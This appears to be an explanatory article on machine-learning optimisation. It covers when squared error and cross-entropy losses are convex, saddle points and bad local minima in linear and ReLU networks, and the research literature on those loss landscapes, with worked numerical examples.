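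Another answer to the same question wrongly concludes that the loss must be convex in the weights of each layer because ReLU and squared error are both convex. A convex function of a convex function is guaranteed to be convex only if the outer function never decreases, and squared error decreases until the output reaches the target. For example, with one weight and a target of 1, the loss (relu(w) − 1)² is 1 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1. Convexity would require a loss of at most 0.5 at the midpoint, w = 0, but the loss there is 1. If the target is −1 instead, the output is always above the target, where squared error only increases, so the loss (relu(w) + 1)² is convex. An output activation such as ReLU or sigmoid can therefore make MSE non-convex even in a model with no hidden layer.

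## Matching the loss to the output function

Squared error has the same problem when a model ends in a sigmoid, which is much more common than ending in a ReLU. The sigmoid, or logistic function, is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It turns the model's raw output z, also called the logit, into a number between 0 and 1, which suits a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event. In a model with no hidden layer, z = w·x is linear in the weights w, so by the composition rule any loss that is convex in z is also convex in w. We can therefore study the loss as a function of z alone.

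### Squared error after a sigmoid

Suppose the target is 0, so that the squared error is σ(z)². The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), and differentiating twice gives

first derivative = 2σ²(1 − σ)
second derivative = 2σ²(1 − σ)(2 − 3σ)

With a target of 0, the second derivative is negative once the prediction σ exceeds 2/3, which happens when z is above ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With a target of 1, it is negative for predictions below 1/3. Squared error is therefore non-convex where the prediction is most wrong. For example, with a target of 0, the loss is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.96 at z = 4. If the loss were convex, its value at z = 2 would be at most the average of these, 0.61, but it is 0.78.

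Switching to another bounded output function would not make the squared error convex. A convex function defined for every z is either constant or grows without limit in at least one direction. The squared error of a sigmoid or tanh output is bounded and not constant, so it can't be convex.

The flat part of the curve also slows training. For target 0, the slope is largest at σ = 2/3, where it is about 0.30, and it shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches 1, which is called saturation. At z = 10 the prediction is 0.99995, almost as wrong as it can be, but the slope is only 0.00009. Gradient descent on z with a learning rate of 1 takes 85 steps to go from z = 5 to 0, and about 11,000 steps from z = 10.

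In a training log, saturation looks much like convergence, because the loss barely changes and the gradient is close to zero. The residuals distinguish the two. If many are close to 1 or −1, the model is confidently wrong on those examples and has stopped learning from them. Large initial weights, large input values and a single oversized step can all cause saturation.

### Bad minima without a hidden layer

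With one example and a target of 0, the loss increases with z, so it has no bad local minimum. Bad minima can appear when the losses of several examples are added together because, unlike a sum of convex functions, a sum of curves with flat, downward-bending parts can have several separate local minima.

In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, Sontag and Sussmann (1989) give a counterexample to what they call the "folk knowledge" that a network without hidden units has no bad local minima, a belief based on an analogy with linear least squares. Their network is a single tanh unit with four weights and a threshold (a constant term, like b in wx + b). The training set has 125 examples, and every input and target is 1 or −1.

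The construction uses five weights, counting the threshold as one. Five input patterns occur 15 times each with target 1, and the opposite of each pattern occurs once, also with target 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), an opposite pattern with target 1 has the same effect as the original pattern with target −1. An output of 0.875 minimizes the squared error on each pattern and its opposite, and setting all five weights to about 1.35 produces that output for all five patterns. The other 45 examples are copies of a single pattern with target 1, for which these weights give an output close to −1. The unit is so saturated on those copies that they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and a local minimum remains near these weights. The MSE there is about 1.59, compared with 1 when every weight is zero.

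Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether a much smaller example with binary data exists. With real-valued data, two data points and one weight are enough. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995) uses a sigmoid unit with the data points (x, y) = (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25). The table gives the three critical points.

| w | Output for x = 10 (target 0.55) | Output for x = 0.7 (target 0.25) | MSE |
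|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 (global minimum) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| −0.53 (ridge) | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.161 |
| −1.57 (bad minimum) | 0.0000002 | 0.25 | 0.151 |

Auer and colleagues add up the errors instead of averaging them, so their values are twice as large. If gradient descent starts anywhere to the left of the ridge and takes small steps, it ends at the bad minimum. At that minimum, the unit fits the second example perfectly and is saturated on the first, which adds a nearly constant 0.151 to the loss.

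Repeating the same trick gives n local minima from n examples with a single weight. An example's loss depends on w only through xw, so a larger x squeezes the curve towards w = 0 and leaves it flat everywhere else. Adding an example with a very large x creates a new dip near zero and raises all the older dips, which lie further out, by almost the same amount, so they remain minima.

With d weights, one can divide n examples into d groups so that each group has nonzero values in only one input, a different one for each group. The loss is then a sum of d separate functions, one per weight, and any combination of their minima is a minimum of the whole. This gives ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25 minima, and 100 examples with ten inputs can produce ten billion. For a unit with a bias, Auer and colleagues prove a count of ⌊n/2d⌋^d.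 These are constructed worst cases, and Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of minima also grows exponentially on natural data.

The bad minima disappear if some weight vector fits every example exactly. Along any straight line away from that vector, each example's raw output either stays the same or moves steadily away from its correct value, so its squared error never falls. From any point with positive loss, the loss therefore decreases along the line back to the exact fit. The loss is still non-convex, and gradient descent can be slow on the flat parts.

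A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no weights fit those labels perfectly. But if some weight vector separates the two classes, moving the weights in its direction reduces every example's error from any starting point, so the loss has no critical points. The difficult cases are those with conflicting examples, as in both constructions above.

### The matching loss

One can keep the sigmoid and change the loss. Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, define a matching loss for any differentiable, strictly increasing output function φ. For target y and raw output z, it is

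ℓ(z) = ∫ (φ(s) − y) ds, from s = φ⁻¹(y) to s = z

The matching loss is the area between the graph of φ and the horizontal line at height y, from the raw output that would give y to the actual raw output z. Its derivative with respect to z is φ(z) − y, the output minus the target. Its second derivative is φ′(z), which is never negative because φ is increasing, so the loss is convex in z. For a single unit with z = w·x, the curvature in a direction v of weight space is φ′(w·x)(v·x)², which is never negative either, so the loss is also convex in the weights. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the total loss over all examples is convex in the weights too.

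For the identity function, φ(z) = z, the matching loss is ½(z − y)², half the squared error. For the sigmoid it is cross-entropy,

−y ln σ(z) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(z))

apart from a term that depends only on the target. For tanh it is ln cosh z − yz, again up to such a term. The convexity proof needs only that φ never decreases, so the idea extends to ReLU, which has no inverse. With a target of 1, the loss ½relu(z)² − z has a slope of −1 at every negative z, whereas squared error is flat there.

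With a target of 0, cross-entropy is ln(1 + eᶻ) and its slope is σ(z), so the slope is largest where the prediction is most wrong. The next table shows how many steps z takes to reach 0 or below when the earlier experiment is repeated with this loss, a learning rate of 1 and a target of 0.

| Starting z | Prediction | Slope, squared error | Slope, cross-entropy | Steps, squared error | Steps, cross-entropy |
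|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 0.993 | 85 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 | 0.99995 | about 11,000 | 11 |

On the two examples from Auer and colleagues, cross-entropy has a single minimum, also at w ≈ 0.013. At w = −1.57, where squared error has its bad minimum, the average cross-entropy has a slope of −2.75, so gradient descent moves away quickly.

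For K classes, the counterpart of the sigmoid is softmax, which turns K raw outputs into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k)/Σ exp(z_j). If y is the list of target probabilities, usually a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the cross-entropy is −Σ y_k ln p_k. Its gradient in the raw outputs is p − y, and its Hessian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. In a direction v, the curvature is

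Σ p_k v_k² − (Σ p_k v_k)²

This is the variance of v_k when class k has probability p_k, so it is never negative. It is zero when all the v_k are equal, because adding the same number to every raw output doesn't change the probabilities. Cross-entropy is therefore convex in the raw outputs, and in the weights of a linear model, as *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) also proves. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) describes the Fenchel–Young losses, a family of convex losses that includes softmax cross-entropy. Any suitable convex function can be used to build one.

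Squared error after softmax, ‖p − y‖², has the gradient 2(diag(p) − ppᵀ)(p − y) with respect to the logits. Here p − y is the cross-entropy gradient, and diag(p) − ppᵀ is the cross-entropy Hessian. The Hessian approaches zero as p concentrates on one class, so the squared-error gradient nearly vanishes even when that class is wrong. The squared-error gradient is also small at the start of training. If all K classes have probability 1/K, it is 2/K times the cross-entropy gradient.

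In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this slows learning in an idealised problem. They study a linear classifier trained on noiseless data by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each of the K classes has one input vector, and all the vectors are perpendicular. For a class that makes up a fraction π of the data, the learning time is proportional to K/π for squared error after softmax and (ln K)/π for cross-entropy. With 1,000 classes, K is about 145 times ln K. For squared error on the raw outputs, without softmax, the time is proportional to 1/π, so the slowness comes from combining squared error with softmax, not from squared error alone.

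If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly and the labels are all 0 or 1, cross-entropy has no minimum, because it approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. A ridge penalty restores a unique minimum.

Cross-entropy's unlimited penalty for confident errors also lets one mislabelled example have a large effect. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) presents the unlimited penalty as an advantage, since a completely wrong prediction has a squared error of only 1 but an infinite cross-entropy. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) treats squared error's limited penalty as an advantage, and describes a model for fast decisions trained on a weighted average of the two losses. A bounded loss can't be convex in the raw output unless it is constant, but the average is unbounded, so it can still be convex. For a sigmoid output with targets of 0 and 1, the second derivatives above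 show that the average is convex exactly when cross-entropy has at least two thirds of the weight.

### Hidden layers remain non-convex

A matching loss removes the non-convexity that the output function causes, but not the non-convexity that hidden layers add. Squared error matches an identity output, yet (1 − ab)² is non-convex. Cross-entropy is also non-convex on this network. With a sigmoid output, input 1 and target 1, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵃᵇ), which is 0.31 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0.69 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The Hessian at the midpoint has eigenvalues −½ and ½, so the origin is a strict saddle, as it is for squared error.

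A matching loss keeps the problem convex in the last layer's weights when the other layers are frozen. It also prevents saturation at the output from shrinking the gradient passed to the layers below when the error is large, although hidden sigmoid or tanh units can still saturate. Training the whole network is still generally non-convex, because the residual term of the Hessian remains and the network's symmetries don't depend on the loss.

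### Choosing between them in practice

The usual advice on choosing a loss comes from statistics. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains that minimising a standard loss amounts to maximising the likelihood of the data under a simple model of the target. Squared error corresponds to a target with normally distributed noise of constant variance, and cross-entropy to a target drawn from a set of classes. These are also the pairings that give a convex loss.

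| Target | Output function | Loss | Convex in the raw outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number or vector | None | Squared error | Yes |
| Yes or no | Sigmoid | Cross-entropy | Yes |
| One of K classes | Softmax | Cross-entropy | Yes |
| One of K classes | None | Squared error | Yes |
| Yes or no, or one of K classes | Sigmoid or softmax | Squared error | No |

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that cross-entropy requires outputs that are probabilities, whereas squared error works for any numerical target. PyTorch's cross-entropy function applies softmax itself, so it expects raw outputs, which the small language model in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) passes in directly. Applying softmax beforehand as well makes the loss bounded, so it is no longer convex in the raw outputs, and its gradient can vanish on confident mistakes.

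The fourth row of the table, squared error on raw outputs, is a serious option for classification. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. Squared error was at least as accurate on 22 of them, even though they kept most of the settings other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy. On the Librispeech speech dataset, switching to squared error lowered one architecture's word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8%. Cross-entropy was slightly more accurate in vision, mostly because of one network, EfficientNet, whose accuracy on the ImageNet image dataset was 77.0% with cross-entropy and 74.6% with squared error.

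To get these results, they had to remove the softmax, which seemed to impede optimisation, and raise the learning rate. On most tasks with 42 or more classes, they also replaced the target of 1 for the correct class with 15 or 30, and for the 1,000-class tasks they gave that class's error 15 times the weight. Swapping squared error into existing code without such changes is therefore not a fair test of it.

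Network width affects the comparison too. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) studied networks with the standard setup of random initialisation and one learning rate for all layers. Quadrupling the width of the hidden layers cuts the largest stable learning rate to about a quarter with squared error, but only to about half with cross-entropy. The squared-error gradient grows with the raw outputs, while the cross-entropy gradient depends on probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. On two image datasets, cross-entropy was clearly more accurate under the standard setup. They also tested μP, a scheme that sets the initial weights and learning rates for each layer so that training behaves similarly at every width. The gap was much smaller under μP, so some of cross-entropy's advantage depends on how wide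 networks are set up.

Accuracy is not enough if the outputs have to serve as probabilities. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) trained networks with squared error on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and found them severely underconfident. This happens because a perfect fit has a raw output of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, which softmax turns into a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 23%, for the correct class. The paper attributes this to squared error not being a proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. That criticism applies to raw outputs that pass through softmax after training. But squared error on the probabilities themselves, known as the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, and raw outputs trained with squared error estimate the class probabilities directly if read without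 softmax.

Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin tested squared error after softmax in a small comparison reported in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (November 2026). They trained a network to sort 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts into 14 types of script. Some targets were an expert's judgement spread over several types, and for these they used cross-entropy, a close relative of it, and squared error. Compared with ordinary single-type labels, the expert's judgements made no detectable difference to accuracy, but they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on small patches of a page from 0.444 to between 0.21 and 0.31. Squared error showed a gain in calibration, but 25 pages had targets that were all zeros. On these pages, squared error pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities while cross-entropy has no effect, so Naryzhnyi and colleagues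 checked separately whether the gain held there. One dataset of this size can't show which loss is better in general.

Squared error is still the normal choice when the target is a real number or vector. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by removing noise step by step, and they typically learn by minimising the squared error between the noise added to a training image and the network's estimate of it. Language models normally use cross-entropy, but *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies squared error to token probabilities in models that generate text through continuous vectors.

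Some researchers have switched from squared error to cross-entropy for value prediction in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A value function estimates the total future reward, and squared error was long the obvious loss for it. *Stop Regressing* (2024) recast the task as classification and reported large improvements across many tasks and several architectures. A 2025 review, *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, lists this use of cross-entropy mainly in games. *Stop Regressing* attributes the improvements to more expressive internal representations and better handling of noisy targets that shift during training. Convexity can't explain them, since both losses are convex in the raw outputs.

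## Multi-layer linear networks: saddle points but no bad minima

A linear network has no activation functions, so its output for an input x is W_D⋯W₂W₁x, where each W holds the weights of one layer. An ordinary linear model could compute the same function with a convex loss. Theorists study linear networks because multiplying weights together is their only source of non-convexity, so its effects can be worked out almost completely. With squared error, these networks have no bad local minima, but they do have saddle points, and training can spend a long time near them.

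Papers count layers differently. Here, depth D is the number of weight matrices, so (1 − ab)² has depth 2 (one hidden layer) and (1 − abc)² has depth 3 (two hidden layers).

### The theorems and their conditions

Let the columns of X be the inputs and the columns of Y the targets, so that L = (1/n)‖W_D⋯W₁X − Y‖². Several theorems involve the matrix C = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ. Each eigenvalue of C measures how much of the targets' total squared size the best linear fit explains along one direction in output space.

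Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that every local minimum is global in linear networks of depth 2. They assumed equal numbers of inputs and outputs, a narrower hidden layer, invertible XXᵀ and XYᵀ, and distinct eigenvalues of C. They conjectured that the result also holds for deeper linear networks.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any depth and any layer widths. The proof still requires that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the eigenvalues of C are distinct. Under these conditions, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle point. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof by showing that each local minimum of the deep network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow one.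 *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) removed the remaining conditions for squared error.

Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, proved the same result for every loss that is convex and differentiable in the outputs, including cross-entropy. They make no assumptions about the data but require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

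Differentiability is essential, as their counterexample shows. It is equivalent to a network with a constant input of 1, one hidden unit and two outputs, ab and ac. Up to a constant, the loss is |ab| + max(0, 1 − ac). At a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 the loss is 1, although a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 would bring it to 0. No small change lowers the loss, because a nonzero a adds about |a| to the first term and subtracts at most ac from the second, where c is still close to 0. Near this point the loss equals absolute error with targets 0 and 1, so a linear network trained on absolute error can have a bad local minimum. With squared error, the first output would add only about a², so moving c slightly away from 0 and setting a between 0 and c would lower the loss.

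### Why a local minimum must be global

The toy loss (1 − ab)² illustrates the main step of Laurent and von Brecht's proof. If the origin were a local minimum, the points (0, b) with small b would be local minima too, because the loss is 1 whenever a = 0. The gradient would then be zero at all of them. But its component along a at (0, b) is −2b, which is nonzero unless b = 0, so the origin can't be a local minimum. The same argument works for (1 − abc)², where the gradient's component along a at (0, b, c) is −2bc.

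For matrices, let A be the product of all the layers and G the gradient of the loss with respect to A. The loss is convex in A, so if G is zero, the loss is at its global minimum. The gradient with respect to the last layer is G multiplied by the transpose of the product of the earlier layers. Suppose the network is at a local minimum and has at least as many outputs as inputs. If the earlier layers map no nonzero input to zero, a zero gradient in the last layer forces G to be zero. If they do map some nonzero input to zero, the later layers can be altered slightly without changing A, as with b in the toy. Every altered setting is still a local minimum, so its gradient is also zero, and together these conditions force G to be zero. If there are more inputs than outputs, the same proof works after transposing all the matrices.

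A narrow hidden layer needs a different argument because it limits the rank of A, and the set of matrices of limited rank is not convex. For two training examples, the input (1, 0) with target (2, 0) and the input (0, 1) with target (0, 1), the best linear map has two components, of strengths 2 and 1. At any critical point, the network has learned each component either exactly or not at all, so there are four possible losses.

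| Components learned | MSE |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Weaker only | 2 |
| Stronger only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

With a single hidden unit, the network can learn only one component, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5. The solution that learns the weaker component is not a local minimum, because turning the network's single direction by an angle φ towards the stronger component changes the loss to 2 − 1.5 sin²φ, which falls as φ increases from 0.

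### Running into a saddle

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights move continuously, and k steps with learning rate η correspond to about kη units of time. For (1 − ab)², the equations are

da/dt = 2(1 − ab)b
db/dt = 2(1 − ab)a

Starting from (0.5, −0.5), the two weights stay equal in size and opposite in sign as they shrink towards zero. The loss falls from 1.56 towards 1, its value at the saddle, and never goes lower.

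When the weights start at (0.5, −0.49), the loss at first follows almost the same curve. But gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, here at 0.0099, so the path can't reach the origin. The loss stays between 1.1 and 0.9 from about t = 0.4 to t = 1.9, then drops to 0.01 by t = 3.2. The weights end near (1.002, 0.998). Starting ten times closer to the line b = −a would keep the weights near the saddle for about 1.15 more units of time.

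Gradient descent reaches the saddle only if it starts exactly on that line, which has probability zero for a random start. Lee and co-authors proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids converging to strict saddles in general, if its steps are small enough. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) cites the theorem alongside a 2017 result that gradient descent can need exponential time to pass a sequence of saddles. Random perturbations or the noise from training on small batches can make escape efficient, under conditions on the noise and the negative curvature.

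### Saddles with no negative curvature

The saddle of (1 − ab)² at the origin is strict because of its negative curvature. Expanding the depth-3 loss gives

(1 − abc)² = 1 − 2abc + a²b²c²

Here the lowest-order non-constant term is cubic, so every second derivative is zero at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, because along a = b = c = t the loss falls when t is slightly positive and rises when t is slightly negative. But the saddle is not strict, and the Hessian there does not identify a direction in which the loss decreases.

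The missing curvature makes escape from the origin much slower. Suppose all the weights start at the same small positive value. Near the origin, each weight w grows at a rate of about 2w at depth 2, but only about 2w² at depth 3. The table gives the time each weight takes to reach 0.5.

| Starting value | Time for (1 − ab)² | Time for (1 − abc)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 499 |
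| 0.0001 | 4.3 | 4,999 |

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at 0.001, that is roughly 320 steps at depth 2 and 50,000 at depth 3.

Kawaguchi proved that all saddles are strict at depth 2 and that non-strict ones exist at every greater depth. In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022) determined exactly which saddles are strict, under the same conditions on the data. If the network has learned some component while missing a stronger one, the saddle is strict. If it has learned the strongest r components but has room for more, the saddle is strict when changing two layers at once can start to add a new component. It is non-strict when, for every pair of layers, either the layers between them or the remaining layers transmit nothing beyond the r components already learned.

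The loss (1 − abc)² has both strict saddle points, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, and non-strict ones, where it doesn't. At (1, 0, 0), increasing b and c together lowers the loss, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −2. At the origin, changing any two weights leaves the third at zero, so abc stays zero and the loss doesn't change. The Hessian there is therefore zero, and lowering the loss requires changing all three weights.

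Achour and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in training by starting depth-5 linear networks near saddles of each kind, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam escaped quickly from strict saddles but typically stayed near non-strict ones for many epochs (passes through the data).

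The theorem about random starts doesn't cover non-strict saddles. For the function u³, gradient flow from any positive u ends at the saddle at zero. But for (1 − abc)², gradient flow can reach the origin only from starts where all three weights have the same absolute value, so a random start still avoids it. Achour and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradient flow on a deep linear network almost surely reaches the best linear map of some rank, possibly lower than the layer widths allow.

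Width also affects training time. In networks with one unit per layer, gradient descent from a standard random initialization can take time exponential in the depth. If the layers are wide enough, it reaches a global minimum in polynomial time, and Achour and colleagues show that it encounters no non-strict saddles on the way.

### Plateaus in the training curve

Training that passes close to several saddles produces a loss curve with several plateaus. In the two-component example, suppose the network has two hidden units and both weight matrices start at 0.001 times the identity. The two components then grow independently, the stronger one twice as fast at first. The stronger component reaches half its final size at about t = 3.6, and the weaker one at about t = 6.9. The loss starts near 2.5, its value at the saddle where the network has learned nothing, and stays there for a while. It then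 drops to about 0.5, its value at the saddle where the network has learned only the stronger component, and plateaus again before dropping to 0.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved these dynamics exactly and found the same long plateaus and rapid drops that appear in simulations of nonlinear networks. Researchers now call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Proofs exist for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that the pattern holds throughout training is still an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

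The pattern depends on the initial weights being close to zero. With the larger initial weights common in very wide networks, training can start closer to a global minimum than to a saddle, according to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025).

Rawal and DeWeese calculated the length of the first plateau for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, trained on squared error. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. The plateau's length doesn't depend on ε if r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. These are the rates in the table for the toy losses, where every layer starts small. Adding layers of ordinary size changes only the constant factor.

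The escape time is also inversely proportional to the length of the average of yx over the data, which measures the linear correlation between inputs and target. If this average is zero, as for y = x² with inputs symmetric about zero, the theory doesn't apply. Rawal and DeWeese found that with a single output, all the features in the target start to grow together, so the first escape isn't split into stages as in the two-output example.

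### A ridge penalty can create bad minima

Adding a ridge penalty, which has the same effect as weight decay in plain gradient descent, changes the picture at depth 3 and above. Consider

(1 − abc)² + ρ(a² + b² + c²)

At the origin the squared error has no curvature, and the penalty adds curvature 2ρ in every direction. The former saddle is therefore a local minimum for any positive ρ. For ρ = 0.1 it is a bad minimum, because its loss is 1, while setting all three weights to about 0.964 gives a loss of 0.29. If the weights start equal and below about 0.1, gradient flow shrinks them to zero.

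As the penalty increases, zero becomes the global minimum at ρ ≈ 0.397. The nonzero minimum remains as a non-global local minimum until it disappears at ρ ≈ 0.472. At depth 2, by contrast, the origin is a strict saddle until ρ reaches 1, when it becomes the global minimum.

*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies all critical points for the matrix version of this problem, in which a product of several matrices approximates a target matrix. This is equivalent to training a linear network on uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. At depth 2, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. At depth 3 or more, bad local minima can appear, and non-strict saddles exist only at particular penalty strengths. For the toy loss, the paper's formula gives a strength of 0.472. At other strengths, gradient descent from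 a random start almost always ends at a local minimum, which may be a bad one.

For the same problem, Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that for almost every target matrix, all global minima give the same product, even though the individual layers can differ. The exceptions are ties between different products, as at ρ ≈ 0.397 in the toy example. They also derived the penalty strength above which the best product is zero. This threshold depends on the depth and on the largest singular value of the target.

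When each layer is a single number, all global minima also have the same Hessian eigenvalues, again except at ties. Without a penalty, the eigenvalues can differ widely between minima. For (1 − ab)², the largest is 4 at the minimum (1, 1) but about 200 at the minimum (10, 0.1).

These results describe the global minima but don't guarantee that training finds one. Kamber and Parhi had to search extensively for suitable training settings at each penalty strength in their experiments at depths 3 and 4.

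### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

The idea that saddles are the main obstacle to training is older than most of these theorems. Baldi (1989), in *Linear Learning*, warned that the many saddles of linear networks could slow gradient descent, and that those with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead out of them. Dauphin and co-authors argued in 2014 that saddles, rather than bad local minima, are the main difficulty in high-dimensional problems generally. The intuition is that a local minimum must curve upwards in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions grows.

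Choromanska and co-authors tried to make this precise in 2015 by relating the loss of a ReLU network to the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet. They concluded that above a certain loss, the number of local minima falls exponentially as the loss rises. The derivation needs seven assumptions. They called some of these unrealistic and posed removing them all as an open problem. Kawaguchi points out that the targets disappear from their simplified loss, so this loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn.

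Kawaguchi's extension to ReLU networks keeps weaker versions of two of the seven assumptions. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Kawaguchi assumes that each path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over this randomness gives a linear network, so the theorems for linear networks apply to the error of the averaged output.

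The independence assumption removes the property that makes ReLU networks nonlinear. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which units are on, and Choromanska and co-authors had already criticised the assumption for this reason. Kawaguchi also acknowledges that the theory does not directly apply to practical networks. The theory does imply that bad local minima in a deep network trained on squared error without a penalty must come from its activation functions and not from depth alone. Such minima do occur, as in the earlier example with two ReLU units.

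## ReLU networks: where gradient descent can get stuck

A ReLU unit that is active on every training example acts as a linear function on those examples. If all the units of a one-hidden-layer network are active on every example, the network is a linear model on the training data, and it stays linear under small changes to its weights. Training can then end at the best linear fit, even if the network has enough units to fit the data exactly.

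For example, take the training examples (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a network with two hidden units. Training adjusts the hidden weights, the biases and the output weights. One possible setting is

(1/6)relu(x + 2) + (1/6)relu(−x + 2)

The output is 2/3 at all three inputs, so the residuals are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3 and the MSE is 2/9, or about 0.22. With other weights, the same network computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x| and has an MSE of 0.

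The setting with an MSE of 2/9 is nevertheless a local minimum. At the three inputs, the two ReLUs receive values between 1 and 3, so both stay active on all the data as long as each hidden weight and bias changes by less than 1/2. The network's outputs on the data then lie on a straight line, whatever the output weights are. The best-fitting straight line for these points is the constant 2/3, so no nearby setting has an MSE below 2/9.

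### A way out that gradient descent doesn't take

This minimum is part of a large flat region. If the 2 in both units is replaced with a number b, and the output weight 1/6 with 1/(3b), the outputs on the data are still 2/3 for every b above 1, and the setting is still a bad minimum. The units have their corners at x = −b and x = b, so the corners reach the outermost examples as b shrinks to 1. When b is below 1, each unit is off for one example, and the network's output can bend within the range of the data. With the best output weights, the MSE is 0.12 at b = 0.5 and 0 at b = 0.

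A path therefore leads from the bad minimum to a global one without going uphill. Gradient descent doesn't follow it, because the first part of the path is flat and the gradient there is zero. Training on small batches might follow it, because the gradients of the three examples cancel at the minimum but none is zero on its own. The weights therefore keep moving and can drift to the edge of the flat region.

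Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, study flat regions of this kind in networks with sigmoid or similar activation functions. They prove that bad minima exist even in some networks with a layer that has at least as many units as there are training examples. If the layers after the wide one never widen again, every bad minimum belongs to a region that can be left without increasing the loss. They expect good initial weights and the noise of small batches to keep most runs from getting trapped. They also conclude that the shape of the loss alone can't explain why such networks train well, so a proof has to use the initialisation, the noise or the data.

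### Almost every dataset has bad minima

The three-point example illustrates a general problem. In *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has infinitely many bad local minima on any dataset that a linear model can't fit exactly. They assume only that the inputs are distinct, the network has a single output and the hidden layer has at least two units. The theorem covers nearly all real datasets, because few are exactly linear.

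The proof constructs a bad minimum the same way the example does. It takes the best linear fit and adds a constant large enough to make it positive on every example. One hidden unit computes this shifted fit, and the output bias subtracts the constant. The other hidden units have positive biases and output weights of zero. Every unit is active on every example, so small changes to the network can't improve on the linear fit.

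Yun and colleagues then show that this minimum is bad by finding parameters with a lower loss. The residuals of the linear fit sum to zero over the whole dataset, but usually not over the examples with the lowest predictions. A hidden unit with its corner between those examples and the rest lets the network correct the two groups separately, which lowers the loss.

The theorem also holds for activation functions that are almost linear, such as one with slope 1 for negative inputs and 1.001 for positive ones, so even a slight nonlinearity can introduce bad minima that linear networks don't have. Yun and colleagues also give an example for sigmoid, tanh and several other activations in which the network can fit the data exactly but still has a bad minimum. The single sigmoid units discussed earlier had bad minima only on data they couldn't fit.

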